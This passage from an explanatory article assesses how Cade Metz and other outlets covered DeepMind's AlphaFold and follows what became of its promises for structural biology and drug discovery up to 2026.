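| Scientific American | "In some sense the problem is solved" (Moult) | AlphaFold "struggles" with them | Mentioned | Would enable quicker drug discovery |

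Metz was more careful about medicine than Kahn, who also suggested that X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy "may become a thing of the past". But Kahn and Nature's report gave readers a better idea than Metz did of what AlphaFold could not yet do, and both mentioned Lupas's earlier X-ray data. None of the five explains that how a chain folds is a separate question from what shape it takes. Nature's report and the CASP release at least avoid the phrase "protein folding problem" and describe the task as working out a protein's shape.

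*AlphaFold 2*, in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, called the pieces in Nature and The New York Times "glowing features". That fairly describes Metz's tone. He wrote of a "long-sought breakthrough" and an "enormous leap in accuracy", and quoted no one who doubted the result. If "glowing" means uncritical, it is unfair, because he also warned about drug development, clinical trials and access to the system. The newsletter's writer was just as impressed, calling AlphaFold 2 "a major protein folding breakthrough", and so probably didn't mean the word as a criticism.

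Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, took a quick look at the wider coverage for Making Science Public on 4 December and found "a lot of stale metaphors", especially in headlines. Several British papers, including The Times of London, called the result biology's "holy grail", and the Daily Mail promised a "riddle that could cure the incurable". She judged most of the articles themselves "relatively sober", though less alert to the dangers of hype than scientists and science writers on Twitter. Nerlich did not discuss Metz's article, but her description fits it fairly well. Its headline is much plainer than the ones she criticised, but his hope that AlphaFold would "unlock mysteries of the human body" is the kind of stock phrase she had in mind.

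João Magalhães and Rik Smit reached a similar view in a broader study of AI coverage in The New York Times, a Dutch newspaper and a Brazilian one between June 2020 and September 2023, a period that includes Metz's article. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the coverage contained less hype than critics often assume but tended to present AI's impact as inevitable. Metz's article does this slightly when it describes DeepMind as part of "a sweeping change" across universities, the technology industry and medicine.

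## How did Metz cover the later releases, and what became of the promises?

When Metz reported on AlphaFold 2 in November 2020, Hassabis could not yet tell him how DeepMind would share it. In July 2021, the company published the method and the source code, and a week later it opened the AlphaFold database with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Anyone could use the database's roughly 350,000 predicted structures for free. They covered human proteins and those of 20 other organisms, including the mouse and the malaria parasite, according to EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021).

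### The database and its confidence scores

Metz covered the launch on 22 July 2021 in "A.I. Predicts the Shapes of Molecules to Come". In the article's summary line, reproduced in University of Portsmouth's *Enzyme researchers partner with pioneering AI company* (2021), The New York Times wrote that DeepMind had "given 3-D structure" to 350,000 proteins, including all the human ones, and that this promised "a boon for medicine and drug design". Metz was more careful in his opening, writing that DeepMind had "released the predicted shapes" of the proteins, as quoted in the pathologists' society ASCP's news digest, *DeepMind Unveils Database Of 350K 3D Protein Structures* (2021).

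The word "predicted" matters because many of the predictions had low confidence scores. Vincera, a member of the forum for the protein-folding game Foldit, summarised the figures from DeepMind's accompanying paper. The database covered 98.5 per cent of human proteins, and 58 per cent of their residues had confident predictions, including the 36 per cent with very high confidence. Biologists had little reason to trust the positions shown for the other 42 per cent.

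These percentages count residues rather than whole proteins, since a prediction can be reliable for a protein's core but not for its tail. Axios' *AI accelerates solving some of biology's longtime cellular mysteries* mistakenly applied the 36 per cent to the 350,000 structures, and Prospect's *DeepMind has predicted the shape of every protein known to science* (2022) mistakenly applied the 58 per cent to whole predictions.

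AlphaFold sometimes gives a low score because part of a protein is disordered, meaning that it stays loose instead of settling into one shape. Such regions have no single correct structure to predict, so a low score there does not mean that AlphaFold failed. The low scores can also help biologists find these regions. Prospect cites an estimate that 37 to 50 per cent of human proteins contain them.

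The University of Portsmouth lists Metz's article among coverage that cited the research of John McGeehan, who directed its Centre for Enzyme Innovation. His team was looking for enzymes that break down plastics. According to Axios, the team gave DeepMind seven enzymes and asked for their structures, two of which the team had already measured. McGeehan said those two predictions were "identical to our crystal structures" and contained even more information. DeepMind also supplied structures for the other five, and he put the time saved at "multiple years".

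This is a good early example of AlphaFold's usefulness, because McGeehan could check two of the predictions against his own measurements. "Identical" was presumably loose, since even two measurements of the same protein differ slightly. His centre was one of DeepMind's early partners, so he was not a disinterested judge. AlphaFold saved him years of working out structures, but his team still had to use those structures to make faster enzymes for recycling.

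### Two hundred million structures

In July 2022 DeepMind expanded the database to about 214 million structures, covering nearly every protein whose sequence was then known. Prospect reported that DeepMind rated 35 per cent of them as highly accurate and another 45 per cent as good enough for many uses. The remaining 20 per cent, about 43 million structures, were less dependable. DeepMind could not check most of these ratings against experiments, because laboratories had measured only about 190,000 structures.

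Niko McCarty reviewed six outlets' coverage of this release for Asimov Press, but not that of The New York Times. McCarty gave Nature three out of ten, partly because it wrote that AlphaFold had "determined" the structures, and gave The Verge four because its headline said DeepMind had "found" them. The summary line on Metz's article the year before had the same fault. New Scientist got nine, despite a headline about cracking biology's biggest problem, because its reporter had asked outside scientists about the database's weaknesses. One scientist pointed out that DeepMind had not yet tackled how proteins fold.

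McCarty made a mistake too, writing that "only 45 percent" of the predictions were accurate enough for many applications. That 45 per cent was in addition to the 35 per cent that were highly accurate, so the true share was 80 per cent.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2 could not predict how drugs, DNA or RNA bind to a protein, a limitation that Metz's 2020 article did not mention. DeepMind designed AlphaFold 3 to make these predictions. It worked with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company it had launched, which Hassabis also runs.

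AlphaFold 3 takes a list of molecules and predicts how they fit together. Its diffusion network, similar to those in AI image generators, starts from a cloud of atoms and moves them step by step into place. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024) reported that the system was at least 50 per cent better than existing methods at predicting how proteins interact with other kinds of molecule.

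Metz covered the announcement in May 2024, and Smithsonian magazine's *Google Releases A.I. That Can Predict How the Human Body’s Molecules Behave* repeats some of his quotations. Deniz Kavi, co-founder and chief executive of the drug discovery start-up Tamarind Bio, told Metz that the system represented "tremendous promise" and could "save months of experimental work and enable research that was previously impossible". John Jumper of DeepMind told the newspaper that the system "tells us a lot more about how the machines of the cell interact".

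Kavi did not work for DeepMind and was well placed to say what drug researchers needed. But as the head of a start-up in this field, Kavi stood to benefit if investors and customers expected AI to speed up drug discovery. The system had also only just come out, so Kavi was describing what it might do.

Smithsonian magazine also repeats Mohammed AlQuraishi's remark to MIT Technology Review that AlphaFold 2 had been "of very limited utility for biopharma" because it could model only amino acids. AlQuraishi, one of the best-informed outside scientists, had been much more hopeful when he spoke to the same publication in November 2020, so he had lost some of his optimism about the use that Metz's 2020 headline had promised.

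AlphaFold 3 was less accurate at predicting how RNA and proteins interact. It could also produce convincing but wrong structures, although DeepMind's scientists said it would usually give these low confidence. Access was more limited than before, since DeepMind at first offered only a free server for non-commercial research. It released the code to academics six months later.

### Experiments continued

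Some observers expected AlphaFold to put experimenters out of work. Stephen Curry, who had objected to the word "solved" in 2020, told Prospect that if he were finishing a doctorate in crystallography, "I'd be thinking very hard about my next career move."

The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, examined 61,638 protein structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024. They found no decline in deposits after the AlphaFold database opened in July 2021. Over 60 per cent of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the opening, so experimenters were not just finishing old projects. They also did not turn noticeably towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

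Experimenters did change how they worked. Molecular replacement, the method Lupas's team had used, needs a starting model, and before AlphaFold that was usually the measured structure of a related protein. Among proteins with no detectable relative in the archive, just under half of the X-ray structures had relied on molecular replacement, and after July 2021 the share rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the period, AlphaFold had supplied the starting model for more than half of the structures solved this way for proteins without a close relative. Rescues of stalled experiments, like the one Metz described in 2020, had become fairly ordinary.

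Hill and Stein suggest two reasons why experiments continued. Structural biologists may prefer the work they trained for, even where it adds little, and predictions leave gaps. AlphaFold typically gives a protein's default shape, whereas an experimenter can measure the shape it takes when bound to a particular drug. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison of around 100 predicted and measured structures, in which about 10 per cent of the residues with very high confidence scores were meaningfully out of place.

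Only 6 per cent of the structural biologists asked said that they always or mostly trust predictions enough to skip experimental validation, according to AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, a blog post that is strongly critical of the AI industry. The others may still find AlphaFold very useful but want to test its predictions.

### More research on neglected proteins

Hill and Stein then looked at other research on proteins, such as studies of what they do and how they contribute to disease. Their method relies on AlphaFold having added much more information about some proteins than others. Of the roughly 570,000 proteins in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database, only about 8 per cent had a measured structure before July 2021. A prediction added little for those proteins, but for the rest it was often the first structure anyone had seen.

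They compared the growth in papers on the two groups from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that reported structures. They used growth rates because the proteins with measured structures had started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each. In simplified form, the effect they estimated is:

effect = (growth in papers on unsolved proteins / growth in papers on solved proteins) − 1

If papers on solved proteins rose from 1,000 a year to 1,100, while papers on unsolved ones rose from 100 to 134, the effect would be 1.34 / 1.10 − 1, or about 22 per cent. Hill and Stein's actual estimates were between 16 and 25 per cent, depending on how they counted papers on several proteins. By 2024 the effect had grown to between 35 and 40 per cent.

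One example comes from Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential for fertilisation in zebrafish, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold led the team to suspect that a little-studied protein, Tmem81, joined two other sperm proteins to form a complex that Bouncer recognises. Further experiments supported the idea, and the journal Cell published the work in 2024.

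The study is good evidence that AlphaFold changed which proteins scientists chose to study, but weaker evidence that scientists produced more research overall, because its estimates are relative. Some of the shift may also have had other causes. Only about 2 per cent of protein papers in 2024 cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers, which looks small beside an effect of 35 to 40 per cent, but Hill and Stein suspect that many scientists use the predictions without citing them. Papers on previously unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often than papers on solved ones, as one would expect if AlphaFold caused much of the change.

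Jumper had told Metz in 2020 that his team wanted "real biological relevance", and in basic research AlphaFold has achieved it.

### Drug discovery has been slower to change

There is much weaker evidence that AlphaFold could accelerate drug discovery, as Metz's 2020 headline promised. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether candidate drugs bind to particular proteins, an early step in making a medicine. They found no significant shift towards the proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted.

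This does not rule out an effect. The estimates are imprecise, the data end in 2024, and drug companies leave much of their testing unpublished. The comparison would also miss any speedup that was the same for proteins with and without measured structures.

Derek Lowe, the drug researcher whom Metz had quoted in 2019, had already explained why the effect might be small. In Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, written after the database opened, he argued that it is "very, very rare" for a missing structure to hold up a drug project. A structure may suggest which compound to make next, but chemists mostly judge whether a compound works by testing it on the pure protein or on living cells. Later, researchers must find out how the body absorbs and breaks down the compound and whether it is toxic, which a protein's shape cannot show either.

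Lowe put the failure rate in clinical trials at 85 per cent. He wrote that drugs fail because researchers chose the wrong protein to target or because the drugs do something else that nobody expected. This is a strong objection to Metz's 2020 suggestion that DeepMind's methods might help predict failed trials.

Hill and Stein's results fit Lowe's argument fairly well, though they also suggest how structures might help in the long run. Before companies will search for a drug against a protein, someone has to establish what it does and how it is involved in a disease. Papers on the disease role of previously unsolved proteins have increased since about 2023, so some of that groundwork may now be under way. Hill does not expect quick results. He told Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that there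 is "no single task that you could fully automate" to speed it up meaningfully.

The hopes about pandemics are harder to judge. Baricitinib, the arthritis drug in Metz's article, modestly helped covid-19 patients, but a different kind of AI had picked it out, so its success is not evidence for AlphaFold. Lupas's idea of using predicted structures to pick out existing drugs against a new virus remains largely untested. DeepMind and its partner left viral proteins out of the AlphaFold database for safety reasons, although researchers can run the published code on them.

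### Isomorphic Labs and the first AI-designed drugs

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a more powerful system that addresses one of the old objections. The chemist Ash Jogalekar had told Prospect in 2022 that knowing a protein's structure does not reveal how strongly a drug will stick to it. According to the company's technical report, IsoDDE predicts that strength better than both physics-based methods and Boltz-2, a leading open-source model. Isomorphic Labs also reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how drug-like molecules fit into proteins.

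AlQuraishi called Isomorphic Labs' new system "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He was especially impressed by its results on molecules very different from those in its training data. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," he said. The company has no plans to reveal how the system works, and outside scientists cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better methods and how much from private data. In 2021, by contrast, DeepMind gave away both the code and the predictions.

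IsoDDE has not yet led to an approved medicine. On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced that it had raised $5 billion and reported "positive preclinical results", from before any tests in people. Its first drug programmes were still on their way to clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

Other companies are further along, but as of October 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Baricitinib does not count, because it was already an arthritis drug when BenevolentAI suggested a new use for it. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, which regulators are due to decide on in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug. Its approval would not be evidence for AlphaFold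 in particular.

The lack of an approved drug does not show that AlphaFold has failed, because Hill and Stein put the usual time from early research to approval at 10 to 15 years, and scientists have had the database for little more than five. So far, Metz's 2020 warning that AlphaFold would affect only a small part of the process has been more accurate than the article's headline.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

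In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to a Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), most of the original authors had moved to other teams, and nearly a quarter of those who had worked full-time at DeepMind had left the company. Jumper, who shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival AI company.

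Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, said the programme's strategy had changed. For nine years it had built projects around single scientific problems such as protein folding. It now concentrates on systems based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, that help scientists with research and may eventually automate parts of it. The AlphaFold team's break-up seems to have been gradual. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, a DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The database and prediction server remain available.

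Metz had reported John Moult's delight at the 2020 result. Moult told Randolph that the decision was "not surprising". "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?" He thought DeepMind had picked structure prediction because it gave the company a clear way to tell whether it had succeeded.

Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict these changes and how other molecules will bind to the proteins. Moult, who works in the field, said there is "a whole string of these problems" and that they "certainly aren't fully solved yet."
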